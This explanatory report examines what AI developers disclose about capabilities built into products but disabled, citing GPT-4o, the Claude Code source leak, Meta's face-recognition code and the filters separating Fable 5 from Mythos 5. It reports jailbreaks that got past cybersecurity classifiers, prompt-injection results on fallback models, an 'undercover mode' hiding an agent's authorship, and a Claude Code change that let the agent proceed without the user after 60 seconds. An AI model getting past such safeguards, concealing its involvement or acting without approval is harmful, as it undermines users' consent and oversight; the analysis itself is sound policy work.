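# What developers should disclose about capabilities their products contain but do not enable

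## How a product can contain a capability that its users cannot reach

An artificial intelligence (AI) product can often do more than its users can make it do. A developer may leave a finished feature turned off in a released product, open a function only to vetted customers, or train a chatbot's model to decline some kinds of request. *Disabled capability* is an umbrella term for anything a product could do, as built, that its ordinary users cannot make it do.

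Disabled capabilities range from trivial ones, such as a singing voice, to ones that could do serious damage, such as expert help with a cyberattack. What a developer should disclose about a disabled capability depends a good deal on where in the product it is blocked and how hard the block is to remove.

### The four layers of an AI product

A chatbot has four layers. The innermost is the model weights, the very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The second layer is the safeguards, which are separate checks on what goes into the model and what comes out. The third is tools and supporting software, including standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and connections to services such as a search engine or an image generator. The outermost layer is the application, with its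 buttons, menus and account types.

Microsoft's *Infuse responsible AI tools and practices in your LLMOps* divides the company's protections in much the same way, into four layers: the model, the safety system, the "metaprompt and grounding" (standing instructions and reference material) and the user experience. It describes the model and the safety system as usually part of the platform and shared by many applications. A company that builds a product on someone else's platform may therefore control only the outer layers and know little about what the platform's owner has switched off in the inner ones.

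A developer can disable an ability at any layer of a product. GPT-4o, a model OpenAI introduced in May 2024, had controls for doing this at every layer, and the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes each control.

A model that takes in speech may be able to recognise who is speaking, which is a privacy risk. OpenAI therefore used post-training (further training after the main run) to adjust GPT-4o's weights so that it would refuse requests to identify a speaker by voice. An early version refused in 83% of the test cases where it should have, and the released version in 98%. These figures measure how often the model refuses, so they don't show whether it could still recognise the speaker.

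*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes other ways developers can work on the weights. They can filter the training data so that the model never learns a dangerous subject. If filtering works completely, there is no capability to disclose, though a user may be able to supply the missing knowledge through the prompt or through fine-tuning (extra training on a small set of examples). Developers can also try to remove specific knowledge after training, which is called "unlearning". The Forum warns that fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore that knowledge with "relatively modest effort".

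GPT-4o can speak in voices other than the ones OpenAI offers, and OpenAI restricted this ability at the safeguards layer. It allowed only a set of preset voices and added a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that inspects requests or answers and blocks or redirects some of them. This one checks the audio as the model produces it and cuts it off if the voice departs from the preset. In OpenAI's internal tests, it caught every meaningful deviation. In a later image product, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, one set of checks can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator, and a monitor then examines the images going in and coming out.

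Singing is an example of a capability controlled by a switch in the supporting software. For the first limited release of Advanced Voice Mode, the spoken version of ChatGPT, OpenAI instructed the model not to sing at all. An instruction is about the easiest switch to reverse, since whoever controls the software can delete it in seconds. But deleting this one might not have restored singing, because OpenAI had also built filters to block audio containing music.

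OpenAI also limited access at the application layer, opening Advanced Voice Mode to only a small group of users at first. Developers commonly do this with a feature flag, a software switch that includes or activates a feature for some builds, users or dates.

### Latent, gated and suppressed capabilities

Three narrower terms describe how an ability can be out of reach. A *latent capability* is an ability that a model has but that does not appear in ordinary use, whether or not the developer knows of it. A *gated capability* is a working ability that the developer allows some users to use and blocks for others. Anthropic's release of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in 2026 is a prominent example. A *suppressed capability* is an ability that a model no longer shows because of further training, but that may remain in its weights.

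The terms overlap. For example, speaker recognition in GPT-4o was both suppressed and latent, if it survived post-training. The distinctions are still useful because each kind of capability calls for different evidence. A developer can demonstrate a gated capability by logging in with the right account, but it has to run experiments to find out how much of a suppressed capability remains. It might, for instance, test a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests.

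The developer's knowledge matters just as much. It may know of an ability because it built it or has watched the model use it. It may only suspect one. A company that has filtered weapons research out of its training data has reason to suspect that the model could still produce such knowledge, since the Frontier Model Forum cautions that models can assemble dangerous knowledge from harmless-looking pieces. Or the company may not have looked. At GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI wrote that it was "still just scratching the surface" of what the model could do. Its testers later found rare cases in which GPT-4o imitated the user's voice without being asked. Without those tests, OpenAI would not have been able to report this behavior.

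If a developer's document does not mention an ability, the model may lack it, the developer may know about it but not disclose it, or nobody may have checked. Outsiders find it hard to tell which. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, compared the documents that several developers had published about their models and found that the differences between them made it difficult to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

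A duty to disclose can therefore cover only what a developer knows or suspects, unless lawmakers or buyers also require testing. On its own, it gives developers a small incentive not to test, since a company that runs no tests has nothing to declare. A duty to test also has limits, because a general-purpose model will attempt almost any task and no developer can try them all. Somebody has to decide which abilities to look for and how hard to look. This work is called elicitation, and it means using prompts, tools, computing time or further training to get a model to show the most it can do.

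### Four questions, and an example

Disabled capabilities differ so much that a single rule for all of them would be either useless or intolerable. Four questions make it easier to compare one case with another:

- Who holds the switch?
- What is the cost to enable, meaning the effort, money, access and skill needed to turn the capability on?
- Can the user tell that the capability is there?
- What harm could follow if someone turned it on?

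GPT-4o's ability to make pictures is a fairly harmless example of a capability that a product contained but its users could not reach. On 13 May 2024, in *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), OpenAI presented a single neural network that generates "any combination of text, audio, and image outputs". The page included sample pictures, such as a robot typing a diary entry in legible letters and then tearing the sheet in half. But OpenAI said it was releasing only text and image inputs and text outputs that day, because the other outputs still needed technical infrastructure, more post-training and safety work.

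Some outside testers had access to image generation before the public did. OpenAI's outside testing ran in four phases between March and June 2024, and in the third phase 65 red teamers (people who probe a system for weaknesses) used a version that produced images. In the final phase, testers used a version in the iPhone app that produced only audio. The public had to wait until 25 March 2025, when OpenAI announced the rollout in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025). Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same title, remarked that the release had taken the company "over ten months".

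Only OpenAI could turn on image output in GPT-4o. The model ran on the company's own servers, and customers reached it through ChatGPT or through an API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model. Neither had a setting that turned image output on. OpenAI would not have had sole control over a model with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. Even after March 2025, the ability was gated for a time because OpenAI did not enable it for everyone at once. Its schedule put Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts first, with Enterprise and Edu accounts to follow and the API some weeks later, so a person with a free account would have it before a large corporate customer.

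How hard it is to enable a capability depends on who is trying. An outsider would have had to break into OpenAI's systems or steal the weights. OpenAI itself needed a good part of a year's work, some of which changed the capability. The company credits "aggressive post-training" for the quality of the version it released, so the generator of March 2025 differed from that of May 2024 in quality as well as access. One could argue that the 2024 product contained only an unfinished version of the feature. The case for disclosure is much weaker for a feature that needs months of further training than for one that an engineer can turn on by changing a flag.

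Anyone who had read the launch announcement could tell that GPT-4o had an image generator that was not yet enabled. A person who only used ChatGPT had less to go on, because ChatGPT already made pictures by sending requests to DALL-E, a separate image model. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT* reported that GPT-4o's own generator replaced DALL-E as the default only with the 2025 rollout. Someone who asked for a picture in the autumn of 2024 got one, and had no particular reason to suspect that ChatGPT contained a stronger generator they could not use.

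OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published on the day of the rollout, warned that without safety controls the generator could create or alter photographs in ways that hurt the people in them, and could supply schematics and instructions for making weapons. Neither danger is negligible, but OpenAI judged that the launch required no evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, beyond those it had already run for GPT-4o.

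When OpenAI made the image generator available, it still withheld some smaller abilities. At launch it did not allow users to edit uploaded photorealistic images of children, and it added a refusal for requests to imitate the style of a living artist. It disclosed both restrictions. Its safeguards also blocked some acceptable requests by accident. On a test set built from red teamers' attacks, the filters alone kept the system within policy 95.5% of the time and let through 94.1% of acceptable requests. Adding the chat model's own refusals raised the first figure to 97.1% but lowered the second to 85.6%. About one in seven acceptable requests in that deliberately difficult set was therefore refused, and a user who received such a refusal might easily conclude that the product could not do the task.

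### Who needs to know, and from which documents

Five audiences have an interest in disabled capabilities, and they need different things. A user wants to know, when a request fails, whether the product lacks the ability or the developer has disabled it. A buyer, such as a company or a government agency, has to judge what it is installing and what the developer might later enable. An independent evaluator needs access to the capability itself, as OpenAI's third-phase testers had, because reading a description is not enough to evaluate it. A regulator may need details that would be dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and NTIA accepts that some disclosures should stay confidential for this reason. The public includes people who never use the product but may still appear in a photograph altered with it. OpenAI lets public figures opt out of having GPT-4o generate their likeness,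 but this helps only those who know that the model can do so.

These audiences can receive very different amounts of detail about the same capability. OpenAI prepared a separate *Model Card for GPT-4o* for FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services. The card repeats that the model generates images but excludes "image capabilities" from its scope, without specifying whether that means image input, image output or both. A federal buyer who relied on that card alone would have learned very little about the ability beyond its existence.

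Most of what developers now publish appears in system cards and safety frameworks. A system card accompanies a model and reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

The first safety framework dates from September 2023, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities in only seven of the twelve frameworks. In the other five, the companies promised safeguards but did not commit to searching hard for the capabilities those safeguards were meant to contain.

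The system card grew out of the model card, an older and more modest form. At a conference in January 2019, a group made up mostly of Google researchers proposed that every released model should come with a model card of one or two pages. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) suggested nine sections, on subjects such as the model's intended uses, its training data and its performance for different groups of people. The researchers were mainly worried about bias, because commercial face recognition had failed on darker-skinned women and buyers had no way of learning this in advance. Their outline has no entry for what a model could do if the developer enabled it. The closest entry covers out-of-scope uses. It is modelled on the warning labels on food and toys, and tells readers what they should not use the model for.

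The gap is understandable, since the paper's two sample cards describe a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector, and neither model had many capabilities to disable. System cards widened the subject from a single model to the whole product, including its safeguards. OpenAI argued for this wider scope in its comments to NTIA, saying that a system's effects depend partly on use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. It accepted that outsiders could reasonably expect information about all of these.

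## Features built into the software but switched off

Much of an AI product is ordinary program code, and developers often finish a feature well before they want anyone to use it. They hold it back with a feature flag. Some flags keep the feature out of the released product altogether. Others leave it installed but switched off on every customer's computer or phone, where the company can turn it on later.

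### Compile-time and runtime flags

A feature flag is a yes-or-no check in the code that controls whether a feature runs. The developer fixes the answer to a compile-time flag when building the release version, while the program looks up the answer to a runtime flag on the customer's machine.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has flags of both types. It runs on a programmer's own computer, where it reads and edits files and runs commands under the direction of a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. *Feature Flags & Hidden Commands*, a guide to the program's source code, uses a voice interface to show how a compile-time flag works. In the source, the voice code runs only if a check of a flag called VOICE_MODE comes out true. Before a release, a tool called a bundler packs the source files together, and for the public version it replaces the check with "false". The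 voice code can then never run, so the bundler deletes it, a step called dead code elimination. The program that customers download therefore has no voice interface, and no setting on their computers can restore it. In the build for Anthropic's own staff, the check becomes "true" and the voice code is kept.

The bundler leaves in code that is controlled by a runtime flag. When Claude Code starts, it loads its flag values from GrowthBook, an outside service for managing flags, and it checks the relevant value before running a feature. *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight*, another analysis of the source, gives an example in which the value is "false" unless the server returns something else. Anthropic can therefore switch on a feature that is already on a customer's computer by changing a value on a server. The customer installs nothing, and the version number stays the same.

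The server can also return different flag values for different users. At the delivery company DoorDash, according to *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a program can send a user ID or country code when it requests a flag's value, so a feature may be on for one customer and off for another. Engineers are supposed to remove flags after experiments and a rollout, but many remain in the code. The company checks daily for remaining flags that nobody has changed for 90 days and reminds whoever created them.

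Companies have good reasons to prefer runtime flags, which let them try a feature on a few users first and turn it off quickly if it causes problems. One of the flags in Claude Code is a "killswitch" for groups of cooperating agents. A rule that discouraged developers from using runtime flags would take away a useful safety device.

Customers receive a disabled capability only if it is controlled by a runtime flag, which leaves the code in the product. If the bundler deletes a feature when the product is built, the product cannot perform it, and the feature is either a plan or a tool for the company's staff.

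### The Claude Code leak

The public rarely sees a company's flags, but a packaging mistake exposed Anthropic's. Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on 30 March 2026, according to *Inside Claude Code*. It released the package on npm, a public registry from which developers download software. The package included a source map, a debugging file that links the scrambled code in a release to the readable original. The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the full source, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, discovered this and posted about it on X. By 31 March developers and reporters were going through more than 512,000 lines of code in about 1,900 files. Anthropic withdrew the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies.

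Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The company said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials and that it was taking steps to prevent another leak. In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, Nolan (2026) noted that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025. The leak included the "harness", the software around the model that gives it instructions for using tools and sets some of its limits, but not the model's weights.

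Kairos, an agent that would run constantly in the background, drew the most attention of the unreleased features. *Claude Code's Entire Source Code Got Leaked via a Sourcemap in npm* describes it as an assistant that watches, keeps logs and acts on what it notices without waiting for the user to type. A second feature, autoDream, tidies the notes that Claude Code keeps between sessions. Once 24 hours and five sessions have passed, it starts a background agent whose tasks include merging duplicate notes and removing contradictions.

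The code also contained an "undercover mode", which lets the agent contribute to public software projects without a signature or other sign of its involvement. *Inside Claude Code* suggests that Anthropic might use it to test unannounced models without revealing them. The mode is for Anthropic's staff, and the public build contains only an empty placeholder for it. Customers had little stake in its disclosure, but the volunteers who maintain open-source projects had more, since they might be reviewing an AI's work without knowing it, even if they had never installed Claude Code.

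Kairos and autoDream have different kinds of flags, although press accounts tended to treat them alike and *Inside Claude Code* describes autoDream as part of Kairos. *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight* shows Kairos behind a compile-time flag, which would mean that the public build did not contain it. It lists a runtime flag for autoDream, and *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) gives the file and line numbers where that flag appears. *Feature Flags & Hidden Commands* also lists a setting that lets any user turn off background tasks, including "dreams", and there would be no point in letting users turn off dreams that the public build did not contain. A customer in March 2026 therefore probably had autoDream on their computer, switched off, but not Kairos.

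### Why the counts of hidden features disagree

Published counts of what the leak revealed range from about two dozen to more than 500. Axios, citing an Anthropic spokesperson, reported "dozens" of flags for capabilities that appeared finished but had not shipped. *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight* counted 89 compile-time flags and more than 500 runtime flags. It also found at least 291 places where the code checks whether a build is for Anthropic's staff, but one feature can need many such checks. *Claude Code's Secret Features*, from the same website, groups all this into 24 or more "major hidden feature systems", a total that includes things like subscription tiers.

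The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Secret Roadmap of Claude Code* counts just over 60 flags, all with names that begin with "tengu", the project's internal codename. The count of more than 500 is also of "tengu" flags, so a difference in definition does not fully explain the gap. The larger count may include Claude Code's usage-tracking events, which have the same prefix and would also turn up in a simple text search.

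Even an accurate count of flags would not be a count of hidden features, because some flags serve other purposes. *Feature Flags & Hidden Commands* takes flags with names such as "tengu_cobalt_raccoon" to be for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users and compares the results. Others control caching. The spokesperson's "dozens" is vague, but it is the closest of these figures to what a customer would want to know, which is how many working features the company has built but not released. A law requiring developers to report their number of flags would produce a large and nearly meaningless figure.

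### Face recognition in Meta's glasses app

A much more sensitive example involves Meta AI, the phone app for Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley camera glasses. On 4 June 2026, WIRED reported that the app contained code for an unreleased face-recognition feature, known internally as NameTag. According to Android Authority's *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026), WIRED found that Meta had added core components as early as January, including three AI models stored on users' phones. One detects faces, another crops them, and the third turns each face into biometric data that the app can compare with faceprints stored on the phone. If Meta activated the system, it would apparently alert the wearer when it recognised someone.

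The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, independently confirmed that the face-recognition code was there, using static analysis (examining a program's code without running it). Each faceprint is a series of 2,048 numbers. EFF called the code "present and active, though not yet exposed to consumers", a stronger description than "dormant", the word others used.

Meta did not deny that the code existed. Its spokesperson, Ryan Daniels, called the findings "merely evidence" that the company was exploring such features, and said that "nothing has shipped to consumers and no final decision has been made". Whether that is true depends on what "shipped" means, because Meta had delivered the components to people's phones without releasing the feature to anyone. The app had more than 50 million downloads, but that is not the number of phones that held the code, since some people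 will have downloaded the app before January or deleted it since.

*Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta removed the code one day after WIRED's report. *VICTORY* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026), EFF's account of the removal, credits the public outcry. Meta did by hand roughly what a compile-time flag does automatically. It could have kept working on the feature in internal builds from the start, without putting the code on customers' phones.

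Earlier in the year, US senators questioned Meta about face recognition in the glasses. They asked, among other things, whether wearers and the people they film could have their biometric data deleted, and wanted answers by 6 April, according to *Wyden, Merkley Demand Transparency from Meta on Facial Recognition Technology*, an announcement from Senator Merkley's office. The components were already on users' phones by that deadline, according to WIRED, while Meta was still publicly describing face recognition as something it was "thinking through". Meta could have built the feature without having decided whether to release it. But a senator, or a person on the street in front of the glasses, would have asked different questions had they known the software was already on people's phones.

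### When a company can reasonably keep quiet

Software companies have long kept unreleased features private, mostly for ordinary reasons. Feature flags reveal product plans, and Axios wrote that the Claude Code leak gave every competitor "a free engineering education". Disclosing unfinished work can also mislead customers. The Algorithmic Bridge found that some of the features in Claude Code looked nearly ready and others experimental, and none had a launch date, so a customer who bought the product hoping for one of them might never get it. Publishing hundreds of flags, most of them trivial tests, would also make the few that matter hard to find.

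These reasons are sufficient for a cosmetic feature. The leak included Buddy, a small animated creature that sits beside the input box and occasionally comments in a speech bubble. *Claude Code's Entire Source Code Got Leaked via a Sourcemap in npm* reports that the code listed a teaser period of 1 to 7 April and a full launch in May. Announcing Buddy in March would have spoiled the surprise without protecting anyone. Buddy must have access to some of the user's work to comment on it, but Claude Code already sends that work to Anthropic's servers. A line in the release notes on launch day would be enough disclosure.

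An always-on agent is different because it changes what the customer has agreed to. Security staff who approved Claude Code in March 2026 approved a tool that mostly waits for instructions. Kairos would start work by itself, perhaps while nobody was at the keyboard, so the staff would need to know which files it could read, what it could change and where its logs went. While Kairos remained behind a compile-time flag, customers did not have it, so Anthropic could reasonably say nothing to them about it. If a later public build included the code behind a runtime flag, Anthropic could activate it between sessions without an update, even at firms that inspect every update before installing it.

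autoDream falls somewhere between the two. It works on the agent's own notes and not on the customer's program, so the damage it could do is limited. But Claude Code uses those notes in later sessions, and if autoDream wrongly threw out an instruction as a duplicate, the user might not find out until the agent ignored it. It also runs unattended. For a feature like this, a short notice before activation and an off switch seem proportionate, and the off switch already exists.

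Independent evaluators also benefit from knowing about runtime flags. If they test an agent with a background mode turned off, their results may not hold if the developer turns it on for customers a month later. To test the mode itself, they need a build or an account with the flag turned on.

### An activation without notice

A small change to Claude Code in July 2026 suggests what can happen when a company doesn't tell users about a change. Until then, when the agent needed a decision from the user, it stopped and waited. From version 2.1.198, released on 1 July, it waited 60 seconds and then went ahead on its own judgement. The changelog, Anthropic's public list of changes in each version, did not mention this. In *Claude Code*, a blog post about the episode, Alders (2026) calls the change a "misfeature" and says that someone who runs several agents at once, or goes to make a sandwich,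 could easily fail to respond in time.

A user filed a complaint within hours, which drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments. Another user found a setting that controlled the timeout and posted it in the discussion. Anthropic released one more version without mentioning the change, then reversed it in version 2.1.200 on 3 July. Alders had Claude Code research most of this timeline and advises readers to reproduce any part they mean to rely on, but the 60-second message comes from one of Alders's own sessions.

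This feature arrived in an ordinary update, and there is no evidence that it had been switched off behind a flag, but the way users responded is relevant here. Some of the anger was about the 60 seconds, but Alders was also troubled that a new default could appear with no changelog entry and no documented way to turn it off. The post also explains how to stop automatic updates, which stops plugin updates too. Stopping updates would protect a user from another surprise of this sort, but not from a runtime flag, because the code would already be on their computer.

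Anthropic publishes a great deal about changes it has released. The *Changelog* for version 2.1.251 has entries on background sessions and mentions that subagents, the helpers that Claude Code gives parts of a task to, now run in the background by default. Unattended work is therefore a documented part of the product, whatever happened to Kairos. But a changelog is organised by version, and a company can turn on a runtime flag without releasing a new version. Notices about flags should therefore appear separately, such as on a dated page or in a message inside the product.

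### What a flag disclosure could contain

A useful disclosure can be short. It would cover only features whose code has shipped to customers and that, once on, would need new permissions, act without being asked, or collect new data. That would exclude Buddy and nearly all of the several hundred flags in Claude Code. For each remaining feature, five items would give a buyer enough to start a security review: what it does, what permissions it needs, what data it touches, who can activate it, and what notice people will get first. The company should disclose the first four when it ships the code and give the notice later, before anyone turns the feature on.

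The table applies the five items to autoDream and NameTag. The function and data entries are based on the published analyses, and the notice entries are proposals.

| Item | autoDream | NameTag |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Reviews and tidies the agent's notes from earlier sessions | Recognises people in view of the glasses and alerts the wearer |
| Permissions needed | To run in the background and rewrite its own notes | To use the glasses' camera for identifying people |
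| Data touched | Notes from the user's past work | The faces of everyone in view, and faceprints stored on the phone |
| Who can activate it | Anthropic, by a runtime flag; users can block background tasks | Meta, which should also state whether activation requires an app update |
| Notice before activation | A message to the user, and to the administrator of a business account, with the off switch | A message to the wearer, and a public announcement for people who may be filmed |

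The two columns reveal that the feature exists, but not its launch date, design or code. If a company thinks even this gives competitors too much information, it can use a compile-time flag to keep the feature out of the public build until it is ready to talk about it. Such a disclosure rule would give developers a reason to stop leaving sensitive functions on customers' devices for months before deciding whether to use them.

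## Abilities blocked by filters or reserved for vetted users

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic offered the same model weights as two products: Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer capabilities blocked, for a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic announced most of its filters and promised to notify users whenever one blocked a request. It also enforced one limit without telling the people affected, but ended that secrecy within two days.

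### One model, two products

Anthropic was mainly concerned about hacking. Models of this class are very good at finding weaknesses in software and writing programs that exploit them. Anthropic had restricted an earlier one, Claude Mythos Preview, to defenders of critical software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said in its launch post for the next model that it added safeguard classifiers so it could offer the model to everyone. These classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those classifiers lifted.

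Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models indicates how much ability the filters hold back. In one test, the model received a set of known Firefox crashes and had to turn one into a working exploit. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that answers when a filter blocks Fable 5, succeeded in 8.8%. Anthropic published no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5 because the classifiers fired in every cyber test, so its results would have nearly matched those of Opus 4.8. The weights behind Fable 5 could therefore write this kind of exploit about ten times as reliably as the product could.

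Calling them two products is a slight simplification, since Anthropic lifts different filters for different people. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that removes the biology and chemistry filters but keeps the cybersecurity ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, any Claude Enterprise customer can use Claude Security, a later product that runs on Mythos 5.1 to scan code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs. This gives customers partial access to the gated model, but they cannot prompt it freely.

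### What happens to a blocked request

Fable 5 checks cybersecurity requests in two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it works). If the probe flags a conversation as suspicious, a classifier trained on examples of harmful exchanges checks it too. The system then blocks or allows the conversation based on both results.

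What the customer sees after a block depends on how they reached the model. In the Claude apps, the system passes the request to Opus 4.8 as a fallback and shows a notice at the time of the block saying which model answered. In the API, the developer's software by default receives a refusal with a category code instead of an answer. Developers can write their own retry, or opt in to an automatic fallback that Anthropic records in the response. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back, and log an event when they do.

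The API gives the companies that build on it a reason for each block, but those companies' users may get less information. Suppose a company builds a research assistant on Fable 5 and opts in to automatic fallback. When Opus 4.8 writes the answer instead, Anthropic notifies the company's software, but users find out only if the company built its product to show them. An AI developer that wants its notices to reach users could ask its business customers, in its terms of service, to pass them on.

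Users also need to know when a filter switched models, because these models often work alone for hours. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in building an exploit, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, the weaker Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task after a filter was triggered. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight might find that the weaker model did most of the work. A message that appears briefly during the night is little use to them, so they need a line in the finished work that marks where the switch happened.

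Anthropic wrote at launch, citing early data, that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback to Opus 4.8. But that average includes sessions spent on essays, spreadsheets and travel plans. In the same post, Anthropic said that most requests related to biology and chemistry would fall back for the time being, so a biologist who subscribed to Fable 5 would mostly get Opus 4.8 for biology. Fallback rates by field would have been more useful to that biologist than the 5% figure, and publishing them probably wouldn't help an attacker.

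### How hard the filters are to get past

Only the developer can turn on a feature behind a runtime flag, but an outsider can sometimes get past a filter with a technique called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of tasks at once. How hard it is to enable a gated capability therefore depends on how well the filter resists jailbreaks, so a developer that discloses the capability should also disclose how it tested the filter.

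Anthropic's launch post reported that an outside bug bounty, which pays people to find jailbreaks, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Page 67 of Anthropic's system card lists caveats that make this result less impressive. The public part of the bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took roughly 1,000 hours, but it targeted Opus 4.8 with filters similar to Fable 5's, not Fable 5 itself. It produced two jailbreaks, each for a single task. The private part did target Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. No participant in either part had API access, so they could not automate their attacks much.

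The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, attacked the final version of the cybersecurity filters. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that worked on single questions. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5 to complete several steps of a malicious task, but it could not reliably get the model to complete a long task from start to finish. AISI called these results interim and warned against using the time its attacks took to compare the filters' strength with that of others, because it was still adapting its methods.

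Another outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. This is compatible with the earlier finding that specialists got part of the way in days, because they developed a new technique. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short, simple cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its standard filters. In June 2026, most people therefore could not enable the capability without permission, but a patient, well-funded team probably could.

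Governments can also decide who gets a capability. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's filters and had the model identify some software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

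The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says there that it sets its filters with a "safety margin", deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

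Many programmers who had never asked for an exploit now lost access to some of the model's abilities. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a developer's blog, reports that users became convinced Fable 5 had got "dumber". Within a day, a rerun of BridgeBench, an outside benchmark, showed that the weights were the same and that a classifier was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. paddo writes that this happened "quietly", which is somewhat unfair, because Anthropic had announced the extra false alarms and promised a notice for each block. But it had not said how many false alarms to expect. Users who saw worse answers had no figure to compare with their own experience, and a rumour spread that the company had weakened the model.

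Outsiders could judge such episodes more easily if developers described jailbreaks in the same terms. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of task it unblocks, how much effort an attack still takes, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. A developer could publish such a score without publishing the jailbreak.

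### Which product a benchmark score describes

When a developer sells one model in two configurations, a benchmark score can describe a version the reader cannot buy. To prevent this, Anthropic's June card states whether each test used Mythos 5, to show the model's underlying ability, or Fable 5, to show what the public gets. The difference is negligible on most ordinary coding work. On SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software repairs, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. On other tests, the difference is larger or Anthropic gives no Fable 5 score.

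| Test | Task | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line coding | 88% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| ProgramBench | Rebuilding a program from its compiled form | 84–93% | Not reported, because the filters block the task | 79–88% |
| Firefox 147 | Writing a working exploit | 88.4% | Not reported | 8.8% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the filters activated in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. Compared with Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 scored 5.3 points higher and Fable 5 scored 1.6 points higher, so the filters removed about 70% of the improvement for the public on that test.

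Fable 5's score also depends on how the tester counts a blocked task. Anthropic scored whatever Opus 4.8 produced after the fallback, which put Fable 5 just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose scores ranged from 81% to 83.4% depending on who ran the test and with what software. If Anthropic had counted every blocked trial as a failure, Fable 5 could not have scored above 79.1% and would have dropped below both GPT-5.5 and the older Opus 4.8. Both methods are valid, since the first measures what a person gets in the app and the second measures what a developer gets from the API without setting up a fallback.

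Anthropic used the stricter method for some tests of Fable 5.1 in September. paddo reports that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero wherever the filters intervened on OSWorld (operating a computer) and AutomationBench (business workflows). For a newer test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic listed both configurations in one table, with 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. In a footnote, Anthropic attributes the gap to the tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The tasks come from fields such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs, and paddo notes that none is about cybersecurity. The word "earlier" suggests that customers may lose less than five points with newer filters, but the table does not show how much less.

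The fallback model also has its own weaknesses. In September Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For the first time, it left the production filters on during these tests. In one test the filters sent 64% of requests to a fallback model. Every successful attack was on an answer from the fallback, and none of the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself was compromised. paddo quotes Anthropic's conclusion that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks on is "slightly less aligned" than Mythos 5.1, because a fallback model sometimes complies where Mythos 5.1 would refuse. The prompt injection tests used simulated attacks of a kind that the filters should catch, so everyday use would involve fewer fallbacks. Even so, a security team that approves Fable 5.1 is also approving Opus 4.8 as a fallback, and needs the test results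 for both.

### The silent limit on AI development

In its launch post, Anthropic told users that they would "be informed whenever" a request about one of the listed subjects fell back to Opus 4.8. The list left out one subject, which appeared only in the 319-page system card published the same day.

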